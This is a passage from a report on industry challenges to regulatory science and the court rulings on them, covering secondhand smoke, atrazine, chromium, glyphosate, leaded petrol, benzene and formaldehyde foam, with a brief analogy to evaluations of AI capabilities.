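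Osteen's finding about the missing advisory group was well supported, since a judge can check it against the statute and the records. His claim that the EPA's usual method would not have produced a significant result was weaker, because the published US figures pass the 95% test. He also called the one-tailed test circular because the agency had assumed in advance that any effect would be harmful. But that assumption came from decades of research on smokers, not from the studies under test.

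The ruling had no direct legal effect on smoking bans. CNNfn's *Tobacco scores court win* (1998) reported that tobacco executives nevertheless planned to use it to lobby against new restrictions and loosen existing ones.

The EPA appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, which heard arguments in June 1999 but did not rule until December 2002. In *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corporation* (2002), the court threw out Osteen's judgment and ordered him to dismiss the case. The report was the EPA's finished position, but it did not determine anyone's rights or obligations or have legal consequences, so it was not a final agency action that the courts could review.

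The companies pointed out that the General Services Administration, which manages federal property, had relied partly on the report when it banned smoking in its vehicles. The judges replied that the administration had made its own decision and could have ignored the EPA. If influence on others were enough to justify a lawsuit, they reasoned, people could challenge almost any government publication in court. Judge Widener, who wrote the opinion and grew tobacco, called the industry's exclusion from the advisory group "unexplained", but said that this did not give the court power to hear the case.

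Osteen's criticisms lost their legal force on appeal, but the judges never considered whether the criticisms were right or whether he had gone too far in second-guessing the agency's scientists. The EPA could say that its report stood, while the industry could say that the only judge to examine the science had rejected it. The companies had also been able to quote a favourable ruling for more than four years. A company that wants delay can gain a lot from a case like this even if it eventually loses.

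The Washington Legal Foundation, which supported the plaintiffs, argued that courts should be able to review a government finding that a product causes cancer, because such a finding can do severe damage. That argument has force, since a company with a genuine grievance has little recourse without review. No court ever remedied the EPA's failure to set up the group that Congress had required.

The companies may have been able to get a hearing by challenging the vehicle ban instead, since it was a binding rule. The appeals court noted in a footnote that they had chosen not to, and that the government had suggested such a challenge might have been acceptable.

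### The campaign behind the lawsuit

Manufactured doubt means deliberately creating or exaggerating scientific uncertainty to delay or defeat regulation. The definition depends on purpose, so an accurate criticism can be part of the strategy.

The tobacco companies developed the approach after studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 they placed an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers that questioned the findings and promised to fund research. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson described the strategy in an internal memo, writing that "Doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind. At that time the companies were disputing the evidence on smoking itself, and the main studies of secondhand smoke were still years away.

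Philip Morris's 1993 files are more direct evidence about the EPA case. In February, four months before the lawsuit, Ellen Merlo, a senior executive, wrote to the head of the company's US business that "our overriding objective is to discredit the EPA report". She also wanted to prevent smoking bans and to get the agency to adopt a new standard for assessing risks from all products.

*Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"* (Ong and Glantz, 2001) uses Philip Morris's documents to trace what followed. The company hired the public relations firm APCO to create The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which presented itself as an independent group concerned about the quality of government science. APCO advised mixing smoking with other disputes, such as nuclear waste and biotechnology, so that the coalition would not look like a tobacco group. Some members may have sincerely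 wanted better science, but the public did not know who had started the coalition or why.

The company also promoted a code of "good epidemiological practices". Much of the code was ordinary advice on keeping records and writing study plans in advance. But Philip Morris wanted it to include a rule that a relative risk of 2 or less is too weak to support a conclusion. Under that rule, the US estimate of 1.19 could not have supported a conclusion, however many studies confirmed it.

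Caution about small relative risks is defensible because bias can easily produce them. Some US courts also look for a relative risk (RR) above 2 when one person sues over an illness. On simple assumptions, the chance that the exposure caused an exposed person's disease is (RR − 1) / RR, which is 50% at a relative risk of 2 but only 16% at 1.19. A regulator, however, has to consider harm across a whole population. A 19% increase may be far too small to show what caused one woman's cancer, but it can still mean many deaths when millions of people breathe the smoke. A fixed cut-off also leaves out separate evidence, such as the proof that the same chemicals cause cancer in smokers.

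The industry's interest in legislation followed from the same dispute. Tobacco companies had tried to get the raw data from the largest US study of secondhand smoke. *Legislating "Sound Science"* (Baba, Cook and colleagues, 2005) uses internal documents to link the industry and its consultants, including Tozzi, to the Shelby Amendment of 1998, which opened data from much federally funded research to freedom-of-information requests, and to the IQA. Both laws also had other supporters. Other industries wanted the data behind EPA limits on fine-particle air pollution, and that dispute was the more immediate cause of the Shelby Amendment. The laws' origins are a reason to watch how companies use them but do not make every request under them suspect, because independent researchers also benefit from access to data.

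### United States v. Philip Morris

The Justice Department sued the major tobacco companies in 1999 under the federal racketeering law. Unlike the challenge to the EPA report, this case required a court to examine what the companies knew and what they told the public. After a trial of about nine months, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that Philip Morris and most of the other defendants had deceived the public for decades, lying about the health effects and addictiveness of smoking, their control of nicotine levels, "light" cigarettes and marketing to young people.

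In United States v. Philip Morris, Judge Gladys Kessler separately found that the companies had publicly denied that secondhand smoke was dangerous although their own staff and consultants recognised the hazard. They had also funded research through bodies that looked independent and used the results to keep the controversy going. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009 and rejected the argument that free speech protected knowingly false statements.

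Kessler also revisited the confidence interval, citing testimony from David Burns, a physician who had advised the EPA's review panel, that the agency had used a traditional 95% interval but tested in only one direction. As Schachtman Law points out, the lower limit is the same whether an analyst calls it one-tailed 95% or two-tailed 90%, so describing it as one-tailed did not resolve the complaint that the EPA had changed the interval late. The companies had a fair point about this part of the EPA's method, even though they had committed fraud over the wider danger.

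### What later research found

Later studies supported the EPA's conclusion. In 1997 Hackshaw, Law and Wald pooled 37 studies and found a 24% higher risk of lung cancer among nonsmokers who lived with a smoker, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 36%. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified secondhand smoke as a known human carcinogen in 2002. The US Surgeon General's 2006 report put the increase in lung cancer risk from living with a smoker at 20–30% and found no safe level of exposure.

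Enstrom and Kabat published the best-known contrary result in 2003, from a long study of Californians that the tobacco industry had partly funded. Kabat was the epidemiologist who had objected to the EPA's change of confidence interval. The two found a relative risk of 0.99 among women married to smokers, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.72 to 1.37, so the study could not rule out the EPA's figure of 1.19.

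The EPA's estimate of deaths now looks low. In 2014 the Surgeon General attributed about 7,300 lung cancer deaths a year among American nonsmokers to secondhand smoke. The Surgeon General also attributed nearly 34,000 heart disease deaths a year to secondhand smoke, and the EPA had left heart disease out of its assessment.

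## Atrazine and chromium: disputes over chemical hazards

The tobacco companies attacked how the EPA had combined other people's studies. Two later disputes over chemicals were about whether officials could use early research at all, and about data that only the industry had.

### The atrazine petition

Atrazine is a weedkiller that American maize farmers use heavily. In April 2002, while deciding whether they could keep using it, the EPA published an assessment of its effects on wildlife. The assessment described experiments in which Tyrone Hayes, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, exposed frogs to very low concentrations of atrazine. Some of the frogs developed extra testes, or ovarian tissue inside their testes. Hayes suggested that atrazine boosts aromatase, an enzyme that turns testosterone into oestrogen. The EPA reported the results without criticism, but found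 no conclusive evidence of harm to reproduction and called for more tests.

That November, three groups filed a correction request: Tozzi's Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, the Kansas Corn Growers Association and the Triazine Network, a coalition of more than 1,000 farm associations and farmers. Syngenta, atrazine's main manufacturer, did not sign it, although the campaign group Beyond Pesticides says Tozzi was working with the company at the time.

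The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Request for Correction of Information Contained in the Atrazine Environmental Risk Assessment* (2002) argues that no finding of endocrine (hormonal) effects in wildlife could be reliable, because the tests for them had not been validated. A validated test has been shown to suit its intended purpose and to give consistent results within and between laboratories. A committee of federal agencies, including the EPA, had said that a new toxicology test must be validated before anyone uses it to support regulatory decisions, and the EPA had acknowledged that it had not yet approved any test for endocrine effects in wildlife. The petitioners wanted the EPA to state that there was "no reliable evidence that atrazine causes endocrine effects in the environment".

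That conclusion doesn't follow, because a well-controlled experiment can be good evidence before anyone turns it into an official test. The petitioners also confused the IQA's reproducibility requirement, which is mainly about repeating the analysis, with validation, which requires other laboratories to repeat the experiment.

### Why validation matters in a young field

Validating a test can take years, because several laboratories have to run the same procedure and compare results. Under the petitioners' rule, a newly discovered hazard would remain officially unproven until the test was validated, however many experiments pointed to it. OMB Watch's *Data Quality's First Test* warned that the petition could cripple the EPA's work on all chemicals that disrupt hormones. In *Truth and Science Betrayed*, McGarity, Shapiro and colleagues (2005) distinguished poor information from incomplete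 information, and considered it a misuse of the IQA to block an agency merely because its information was incomplete.

A developer could make the same argument about AI. Dangerous-capability evaluations have no equivalent of an officially validated test, and a model could be obsolete before anyone finished validating one.

The petitioners had a point, since early methods often give results that other laboratories cannot repeat. But a strict validation rule would also stop a company from using its own unvalidated tests to show that a product is safe.

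### What the EPA changed

In March 2003, EPA scientists Frankenberry, Lin and colleagues replied in *EPA Response to Comments from Syngenta and its Contractors* that EPA had never claimed in the assessment that atrazine "causes" hormone effects, only that possible effects deserved more study. They made "minor editorial changes" to remove any ambiguity. In the revised assessment, EPA called for more definitive testing once suitable methods existed, and did not treat hormone disruption as "a legitimate regulatory endpoint at this time", meaning an effect that could justify a restriction.

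They refused to say there was no reliable evidence. They explained that, under the pesticide regulations, the EPA does not reject data "merely because they were not developed in accordance with suggested protocols". A lack of validation can reduce a study's weight but does not exclude it.

The petitioners declared victory anyway. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *EPA Acts on Atrazine Data Quality Petition* (2003) announced that the agency had changed its position. The petitioners had lost the argument about validation, but they had a statement that growers could use. The petition's effect is hard to judge, because the EPA had already called the evidence inconclusive and planned an outside review.

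Syngenta's narrower criticisms, made in ordinary public comments, led to clearer scientific corrections. Frankenberry and colleagues agreed to stop relying on a marine study with "major problems". They also deleted speculation that atrazine had combined with other chemicals to harm wildlife, and raised the concentration in food that they assumed was harmless to small mammals from 10 to 50 parts per million.

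### What later reviews concluded

An outside scientific panel reviewed the frog studies in June 2003. According to extracts that the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness (2005) published, the panel accepted a causal link as a hypothesis but found the existing data unsuitable for assessing ecological risk. The petitioners were therefore right that the evidence was weak, although the panel based its conclusion on flaws it found in the studies. Before the meeting, EPA staff had written that the data did not establish that atrazine "will or will not" harm amphibian development. The Fox News column *Freaky Frogs Not Linked With Herbicide Says EPA* quoted this statement and presented it as a rejection of Hayes.

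The EPA then ordered Syngenta to run new studies. According to Syngenta's *Fast Facts*, two laboratories examined 3,200 frogs, and the EPA inspected the data. In 2007 the EPA concluded that atrazine does not harm the development of amphibians' sex organs and that there was no compelling reason for more tests. The outside panel agreed, according to The Colorado Independent's *Frogs Take on EPA and Atrazine — and Lose* (2007).

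This didn't end the dispute. Syngenta's laboratories had tested a single species, the African clawed frog. In 2010 Hayes reported that about a tenth of the genetically male clawed frogs he had exposed to atrazine became females that could breed. In a 2012 paper that Syngenta quotes, EPA staff still found no clear and consistent effects across species. The official reviews have favoured the petitioners on the narrow question of frogs' sex organs. But the EPA ordered the larger experiment because it took the early findings seriously. If it had agreed that they were worthless as evidence, it would have had much less reason to order the experiment.

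### Chromium in the workplace

Hexavalent chromium is a form of the metal used in plating and pigments, and welding stainless steel releases it. Scientists have known since about 1950 that workers who inhale it get more lung cancer. But the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets US workplace limits, still allowed 52 micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³), a level first recommended in 1943 to prevent damage to workers' noses. In 1993 the consumer group Public Citizen and a trade union asked OSHA to lower the limit to 0.25 µg/m³. A federal appeals court later ordered OSHA to act, and in October 2004 the agency proposed a limit of 1 µg/m³.

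*Selected science* (Michaels, Monforton and Lurie, 2006) traces the companies' response through industry and court records. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, which had sued OSHA over the limit, but the article's main claims rest on documents. In 1996 consultants from ChemRisk met chromium companies and outlined a plan to obtain the raw data from an unpublished, EPA-funded study of Baltimore workers. According to the minutes, the purpose was "to forestall the [OSHA] rulemaking". The industry paid its consultants through lawyers, which helped it keep their work confidential.

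The Baltimore study, published in 2000, covered more than 2,300 workers and found increased lung cancer at exposures far below the legal limit. Exponent, another consultancy, got the raw data through a freedom-of-information request and reanalyzed it, dividing the workers into six groups by their highest annual exposure. Only the group above about 95 µg/m³ had a statistically significant excess of lung cancer deaths. Industry groups argued that chromium might be harmless below some threshold.

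OSHA replied in *Occupational Exposure to Hexavalent Chromium* (2006) that deaths exceeded the expected number in every group exposed to more than 3.7 µg/m³, and that the groups were too small for the results to be statistically significant. Robert Park, of the federal institute for workplace health research, had told a hearing that this method would find a "threshold" in any dataset. If an analyst divides the data into small enough groups, the least-exposed groups will always contain too few deaths for a statistically significant result.

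The industry also paid for a study of four newer plants with lower exposures, two in the United States and two in Germany. The researchers planned to combine data from all four because each plant had too few workers to give a clear answer alone. The sponsors received the final report in September 2002. The researchers later separated the results by country and, in the German paper, merged the low and middle exposure groups. The table gives the odds of dying from lung cancer relative to the comparison group, with 95% confidence intervals.

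| Average exposure | Four plants, unpublished report | German plants, later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 µg/m³ | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| 1.2 to 5.8 µg/m³ | 4.9 (1.5–16.0) | Merged into the comparison group |
| 5.8 µg/m³ and above | 20.2 (6.2–65.4) | 6.9 (2.6–18.2) |

The middle group mattered most to OSHA, because its exposures started just above the proposed limit. After the groups were merged, only the most exposed workers appeared to be at risk.

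Michaels and colleagues also complain that the split made the overall increase in deaths statistically insignificant. This is only partly fair, because the choice of comparison population explains much of the change. The 2002 report found a significant overall increase of 66% when it used German national death rates for comparison, and a non-significant 37% when it used German state rates. A UK government table lists 3 lung cancer deaths in the published American half and 22 in the German half, which used state rates. Together these are about 36% more than expected, almost the same as the 37% in the 2002 report. Local rates are often the better choice because smoking varies by region, but merging the exposure groups is harder to defend.

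In October 2004, OSHA asked for new data on workers with low exposure, including those at one of the American plants. The industry did not provide the four-plant report. The American half appeared in a journal a few weeks before the April 2005 comment deadline, and three trade associations cited it. One warned that ignoring it would be "arbitrary and capricious". Michaels's team traced the full report through the bankruptcy of the foundation that had managed the study. Public Citizen gave the full report to OSHA in June, and the researchers sent in the German half in October.

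The researchers said they had separated the countries because the American plants measured chromium in air and the German plants in urine, and that a journal had rejected the German paper. The different measurements were a real complication, but the researchers had known about them when they combined the plants. Kate McMahon-Lohrer, a lawyer for the industry, told Frazer (2006), in *Shiny Science*, that OSHA did receive the study and that it had not changed the agency's conclusions about risk. Both statements are accurate, but OSHA had the full report only because the industry's opponents supplied it. She had also told *USA Today* that OSHA would not have accepted the research before a journal published it. Michaels called that false, since regulators regularly consider unpublished work.

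### Where the chromium industry was right

OSHA described lung cancer among aircraft workers as rising slightly with years of exposure, and Exponent objected that the trend was not statistically significant. OSHA replied, incorrectly, that a trend with a p-value of 0.2 has an 80% chance of not being due to luck. A p-value of 0.2 means that if chromium had no effect, chance would still produce a trend at least this strong about 20% of the time. It does not give the probability that the effect is real. Exponent was right that this trend was weak evidence, although a non-significant trend can be genuine, as OSHA maintained.

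OSHA also accepted that Exponent could be right about why rats in one experiment developed tumours after large weekly doses but not after the same total in smaller, more frequent doses. The large doses might have caused tumours by severely damaging the lungs. However, a different chromium compound caused tumours in the same experiment without such damage.

OSHA relied on some industry-funded research. It based its risk estimates on data from the Baltimore workers and on an industry-commissioned study of a plant in Painesville, Ohio, which gave lower estimates. Some commenters wanted OSHA to use only the Baltimore data, but OSHA kept both because it judged both to be of high quality.

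### How the chromium rule ended

In February 2006 OSHA set the limit at 5 µg/m³, a tenth of the old one but five times its own proposal. It estimated that 10 to 45 of every 1,000 workers exposed at that level for 45 years would get lung cancer as a result, compared with about 2 to 9 at 1 µg/m³. OSHA called the remaining risk "clearly significant" but chose the higher limit because it found that welders, aircraft painters and many electroplating shops could not feasibly meet the lower one. The industry got this weaker limit even though it had lost most of the scientific argument.

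Public Citizen and the steelworkers' union challenged the limit as too weak, while an association of electricity companies argued that it should not cover their power plants. Most of the other industry challengers withdrew, according to Public Citizen. The appeals court upheld the limit and ordered OSHA to reconsider only its rules on telling workers about their exposure. Rendell (2009) explained for the court in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. United States Department of Labor* that OSHA's factual findings stand if substantial evidence supports them, meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept. Agencies can still lose under this standard, which another appeals court had used to strike down a ban on formaldehyde foam.

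OSHA issued the chromium limit almost 13 years after the first petition. The records show that the industry wanted to delay the limit, but not how much of the delay it caused, because OSHA had also been slow for its own reasons.

### Comparing the techniques

Researchers have sorted this kind of conduct into categories. *The Devil they Knew*, a study of documents from makers of the long-lasting chemicals called PFAS, uses categories adapted from White and Bero (2010). *The Science for Profit Model* is broader and includes attempts to change the rules for how officials use science.

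| Technique | Example | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | Exponent's six exposure groups | Influencing how people interpret science |
| Demand for raw data | The request for the Baltimore records | None by itself; it made the reanalysis possible |
| Splitting a dataset | The four-plant chromium study | Suppressing unfavourable research |
| Funding other studies | The Painesville study; Syngenta's frog experiments | Funding and publishing favourable research |
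| Attack on methods | The claim that unvalidated tests prove nothing | Shaping the rules for using science |

The categories describe what a company did and are a poor guide to whether its science was wrong. Syngenta's frog experiments fit the fourth row, but the EPA had ordered them and checked the data. Independent scientists also ask for raw data and reanalyse each other's work. Better tests are whether the researchers kept to their original plan and whether regulators saw all the results. The four-plant study fails both.

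### The glyphosate retraction

A company can also hide who wrote a paper. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* which concluded that Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate weedkiller, posed no health risk to humans. Regulators and other scientists cited the review for years. Lawsuits by cancer patients made Monsanto's internal emails public in 2017. In one, a company scientist proposed that Monsanto staff write a new paper for outside experts to edit and sign, and recalled that the company had handled the 2000 review this way.

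The journal retracted the review in late 2025. Martin van den Berg, its co-editor-in-chief, explained that Monsanto employees had apparently contributed to the writing without disclosure and that the authors may have received undisclosed payments. He also objected that the conclusions on cancer relied entirely on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other long-term studies existed at the time.

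Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says that Monsanto's contribution did not amount to authorship and that the paper's acknowledgements disclosed it. Bayer also points out that regulators around the world have found glyphosate safe to use based on a much larger body of research. Any regulator that treated the review as independent support for Monsanto's own studies was in effect counting the same evidence twice, although the retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer.

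## Court rulings on leaded petrol, benzene and formaldehyde

A court upheld OSHA's chromium limit because a reasonable person could accept the evidence for it. Other agencies work under different statutes, and the wording of the statute can matter as much as the science. Between 1976 and 1983, US courts let the EPA cut the lead in petrol on suggestive evidence. But they struck down a workplace limit on benzene, a known cause of leukaemia, and a ban on foam that gave off formaldehyde, which had caused cancer in rats.

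### Lead in petrol

Refiners had added lead to petrol since 1923 to stop engines from knocking. The Clean Air Act let the EPA control or prohibit a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency found that lead from exhausts presented "a significant risk of harm", particularly to city children, and ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in steps to an average of 0.5 grams a gallon. Ethyl Corporation and other companies sued.

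Both sides agreed that lead is poisonous in large amounts, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food, water and old paint, so nobody could isolate the harm from cars. The EPA set a warning level of 40 micrograms (µg) of lead per 100 grams of blood and calculated how much airborne lead would bring a person to that level. In an earlier experiment, a man who consumed 600 µg of lead a day had reached it. About 10% of the lead in food enters the blood, so he was absorbing about 60 µg a day. An ordinary diet accounts for 20 to 30 µg of that, leaving 30 to 40 µg to come from the air. An adult who breathes 20 cubic metres of air a day and absorbs 30% of the lead in it would take in 30 µg if the air contained 5 µg per cubic metre (20 × 5 × 0.3 = 30). Parts of several large American cities had that much lead in their air.

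Two small laboratory studies gave results close to this calculation. Population studies were less clear. Blood lead rose with lead in the air within a city, but not consistently from one city to another, and none of the researchers had been able to control for diet. The EPA also suggested, explicitly as a hypothesis, that small children swallow exhaust lead in street dust.

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit upheld an EPA rule limiting lead in petrol by five votes to four, after a three-judge panel had rejected it in 1974. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that a person can be in danger without being harmed, so a law about danger lets an agency act before anyone proves harm. Ethyl argued that the harm must at least be probable. Wright replied that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of grave harm can be enough.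 He wrote that the EPA could rely on "the inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies", but not on hunches. He added that the court might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead on the same evidence.

Judge Wilkey, dissenting, thought this allowed the EPA to speculate. He wanted the agency to identify how much lead cars add to the body and show that this amount causes a significant hazard. He also complained that the EPA had not told the companies which of the many studies in its files it would rely on. The majority answered that the studies had been in a public file for months. Wilkey's complaint about procedure is stronger, because critics can't comment usefully on evidence until they know what an agency thinks it proves. His demand for proof that lead from cars was a significant hazard by itself would have been very hard to meet while people were absorbing lead from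 several sources.

Two judges in the majority disagreed about how closely courts should examine the science. Chief Judge Bazelon wanted "technically illiterate judges" to concentrate on whether the agency had exposed its reasoning to criticism. Judge Leventhal thought judges had to learn enough of the science to recognise an irrational decision. The Supreme Court weakened Bazelon's approach in 1978, when it barred judges from imposing procedures that Congress had not required.

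### The costs of acting and not acting

An agency can err by failing to act on a real hazard or by restricting a product that turns out to be harmless, and these errors rarely have equally serious consequences. Lawyers for the EPA described its decision on lead as a choice between the risks of underprotection and overprotection.

Suppose that H is the cost of ignoring a real hazard, C is the cost of restricting a harmless product, and p is the probability that the hazard is real. If a restriction would prevent the harm, it has the lower expected cost when:

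p > C / (C + H)

If regulating a harmless substance is as bad as ignoring a real hazard, the agency should act when the hazard is more likely than not. If ignoring a real hazard is nine times as bad, a probability above 10% is enough. Wright concluded that the risk needed to justify regulation falls as the possible harm grows, though he did not use this formula.

One objection is that nobody knows p or H very well for a new hazard, so an official could justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster. Officials can also underestimate C. McGarity (2019) considers the removal of lead from petrol a striking success, but MTBE, an additive that eased the transition, polluted groundwater used for drinking. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to check for this kind of problem before it prohibited an additive, but the judges noted that, on its face, this duty did not cover a rule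 that only reduced lead.

### Benzene in the workplace

The workplace safety law defines a standard as a measure "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". For toxic substances, OSHA must also choose the limit that best ensures, as far as feasible, that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health". OSHA concluded that it had to set the lowest feasible limit for any carcinogen unless someone proved that a higher level was safe. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm.

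The evidence of harm from high exposures to benzene was strong. A study of two Ohio factories had found at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia among people who worked there in the 1940s, although the report wrongly suggested that their exposures had generally been no higher than 15 ppm. OSHA had little evidence of harm at 10 ppm. It estimated that the lower limit would cost $82,000 per protected worker in the refineries that made benzene, but did not estimate how many deaths the limit would prevent.

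The Supreme Court rejected the limit by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (Stevens, 1980). Stevens wrote the plurality opinion, the leading opinion when no majority agrees on all the reasons. He held that a workplace could be safe without being free of all risk, and that OSHA first had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk under the existing limit.

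Stevens wrote that if a drink of chlorinated water had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, he wrote, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. He did not require scientific certainty, and he allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Because of his ruling, OSHA later estimated cancer cases per 1,000 workers for chromium.

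Justice Powell would also have required OSHA to weigh costs against benefits, a requirement the Supreme Court rejected in its 1981 ruling on cotton dust. Justice Rehnquist thought Congress had given OSHA too much power with too little guidance. Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, accused the plurality of inventing the significant-risk test and making workers bear the consequences of medical uncertainty. He had a good textual argument, because the provision on toxic substances does not mention significant risk. But OSHA's approach would have allowed very costly limits on tiny risks.

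OSHA adopted the same 1 ppm limit in 1987, after estimating the risk. The lack of an estimate had delayed the limit by nine years.

### Formaldehyde foam

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can ban a product that poses an "unreasonable risk of injury", but a court may uphold the ban only if "substantial evidence on the record taken as a whole" supports the agency's findings. In 1982 the CPSC banned urea-formaldehyde foam, an insulation that installers pumped into walls, from homes and schools.

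In the CPSC's measurements from 1,164 homes with the foam, formaldehyde in the air averaged 0.08 ppm over nine years, compared with 0.03 ppm in 103 homes without it. The agency took its cancer evidence from an experiment in which 240 rats breathed an average of 14.3 ppm for six hours a day, five days a week. After two years, 103 of them had nasal cancers. Using both sets of data, a computer model estimated that a person who spent 16 hours a day in a home with the foam for nine years would have an extra cancer risk of up to 51 in a million, with a lower limit of zero.

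The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals struck down the ban. Clark (1983), in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission*, pointed out that people had complained about the foam in 827 of the 1,164 homes. The CPSC wanted to know the risk in an average home, so it should have tested homes chosen at random. The CPSC also had laboratory tests on nine foam-filled panels, but the panels had spent months under plastic sheeting in an open carport, and two unusually high results had almost doubled the average.

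Canadian measurements show that the objection to the sample was sound. Homes that were the subject of inquiries averaged 0.054 ppm, randomly selected homes with foam 0.040 ppm, and homes without foam 0.034 ppm. The increase from foam was therefore 0.020 ppm based on the first group, but only 0.006 ppm based on the random sample. These figures are also uncertain because the Canadian researchers did not account for the age of the foam, which gives off less gas over time.

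Clark's objections to the rat study are more mixed. He wrote that "it is not good science to rely on a single experiment" for a precise estimate of human risk, and noted that 20 more or fewer cancers would have changed the result drastically. But with 103 cancers in 240 rats, the 95% margin of error is about 15 either way, so a difference of 20 is more than chance would usually produce. Applying the result to people who breathed about 180 times less formaldehyde was much more uncertain. Rats exposed to 2 or 5.6 ppm had not developed a statistically significant number of cancers. The judges mentioned this in a footnote, and in another they questioned the model's assumption that there is no safe dose, but they did not rule on it.

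The industry relied on 11 studies covering about 10,000 workers, none of which found a significant increase in cancer. Clark accepted that the studies were too small to detect a risk of about 1 in 20,000 and did not prove the foam safe. The ban failed because the CPSC's own data could not support its risk estimate.

The CPSC also had many reports of coughing, headaches and irritated eyes. Clark agreed that these reports pointed to a real problem but said they did not show how likely the symptoms were. An expert committee had estimated that "somewhat less than 20%" of healthy adults might react at 0.25 ppm, a level the foam usually exceeded only in its first few months. Clark dismissed this estimate because the committee had not said how severe the reactions would be. He also held that phrases such as "up to 51 in a million" gave judges no basis for deciding whether the evidence was substantial.

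None of the three judges dissented. The CPSC asked for a rehearing and still considered the foam hazardous that October (CPSC, 1983). The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court, although CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted* quotes the Solicitor General as denying that he disagreed with the ban. In 2004, the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified formaldehyde as a human carcinogen, which supports the CPSC's general concern but not its estimate of the foam's risk.

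### Two standards for reviewing evidence

The court judged the lead rule under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the usual test of whether an agency decided rationally. Under the substantial-evidence test, a court decides whether the agency's conclusion has enough support in the whole record, including the evidence against it. The Fifth Circuit believed Congress had chosen the substantial-evidence test for consumer products because it wanted closer scrutiny.

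Other judges see little difference between the two tests. Antonin Scalia, then on the D.C. Circuit, wrote in 1984 that an agency needs the same amount of factual support under either. OSHA also won the chromium case under the substantial-evidence test, so the choice of test doesn't reliably predict the result.

What the statute requires the agency to prove often matters more. The EPA only had to show that exhaust lead endangered people. If the Clean Air Act had required proof that it was already making people ill, the same studies might well not have been enough. The CPSC had to prove an unreasonable risk, which meant weighing the likelihood and severity of injuries against the burden on manufacturers and consumers. It could not do that without knowing roughly how likely the injuries were.

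### Predictions at the edge of science

Judges defer most to agencies when a decision depends on a scientific prediction. When licensing nuclear power plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumed that permanently stored waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged this assumption as too optimistic, but the Supreme Court upheld it 8–0. O'Connor (1983) wrote in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* that courts must generally be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". The commission had also disclosed the uncertainty and made cautious estimates elsewhere, which helped its case.

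This deference protects a decision to allow a product as much as a decision to restrict it. But Adler (2021) argues in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* that judges should defer less readily when a decision restricts constitutional rights, even if it depends on technical findings.

### What changed in 2024 and 2025

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves, ending 40 years of deference to agencies on ambiguous laws. The Administrative Procedure Act still requires judges to defer to agencies on facts and policy choices. Congress can also give an agency discretion by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate".

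In the leaded petrol case, the D.C. Circuit gave "great deference" to the EPA's view that "will endanger" means a significant risk of harm. Wright also thought the EPA's interpretation was correct, but a court today would have to interpret the phrase for itself. It could still treat the blood studies as the D.C. Circuit did.

*FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) concerned flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes. A company must show that a new tobacco product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health" before selling it, so gaps in the evidence count against the company. Two companies complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told applicants they might not need long-term studies, then rejected their products for lack of strong evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned a ruling in their favour, finding that the FDA's decisions were consistent enough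 with its earlier guidance. An agency can change its position if it acknowledges the change, gives good reasons and considers whether people had relied on the old position. The Court sent back the question of whether the FDA's failure to consider the companies' marketing plans mattered.

Yale Journal on Regulation's *Summer 2025 Fourth Edition Update Memo* (2025) groups that case with *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) under "hard look" review, in which judges closely examine an agency's reasons. In *Ohio*, the Supreme Court temporarily blocked an air pollution plan because the EPA had probably failed to answer an important objection. Agencies can still lose in court for explaining a decision poorly, even on a technical subject.

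*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) was about a railway that would carry oil out of Utah. Opponents said the federal environmental report should have covered the effects of more drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that the lower court had not given the agency the "substantial judicial deference" it was due, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* explains that the ruling is compatible with *Loper Bright* because the Court treated a project's likely effects, and their significance, as questions of fact.

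It is unclear how widely the railway ruling applies. The law in that case requires agencies only to study environmental effects, not to reach a particular decision, so judges may defer less when an agency bans a product. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, contrasts the Court's sudden enthusiasm for deference with its recent hostility to agency power.

### Applying the rulings to AI evaluations

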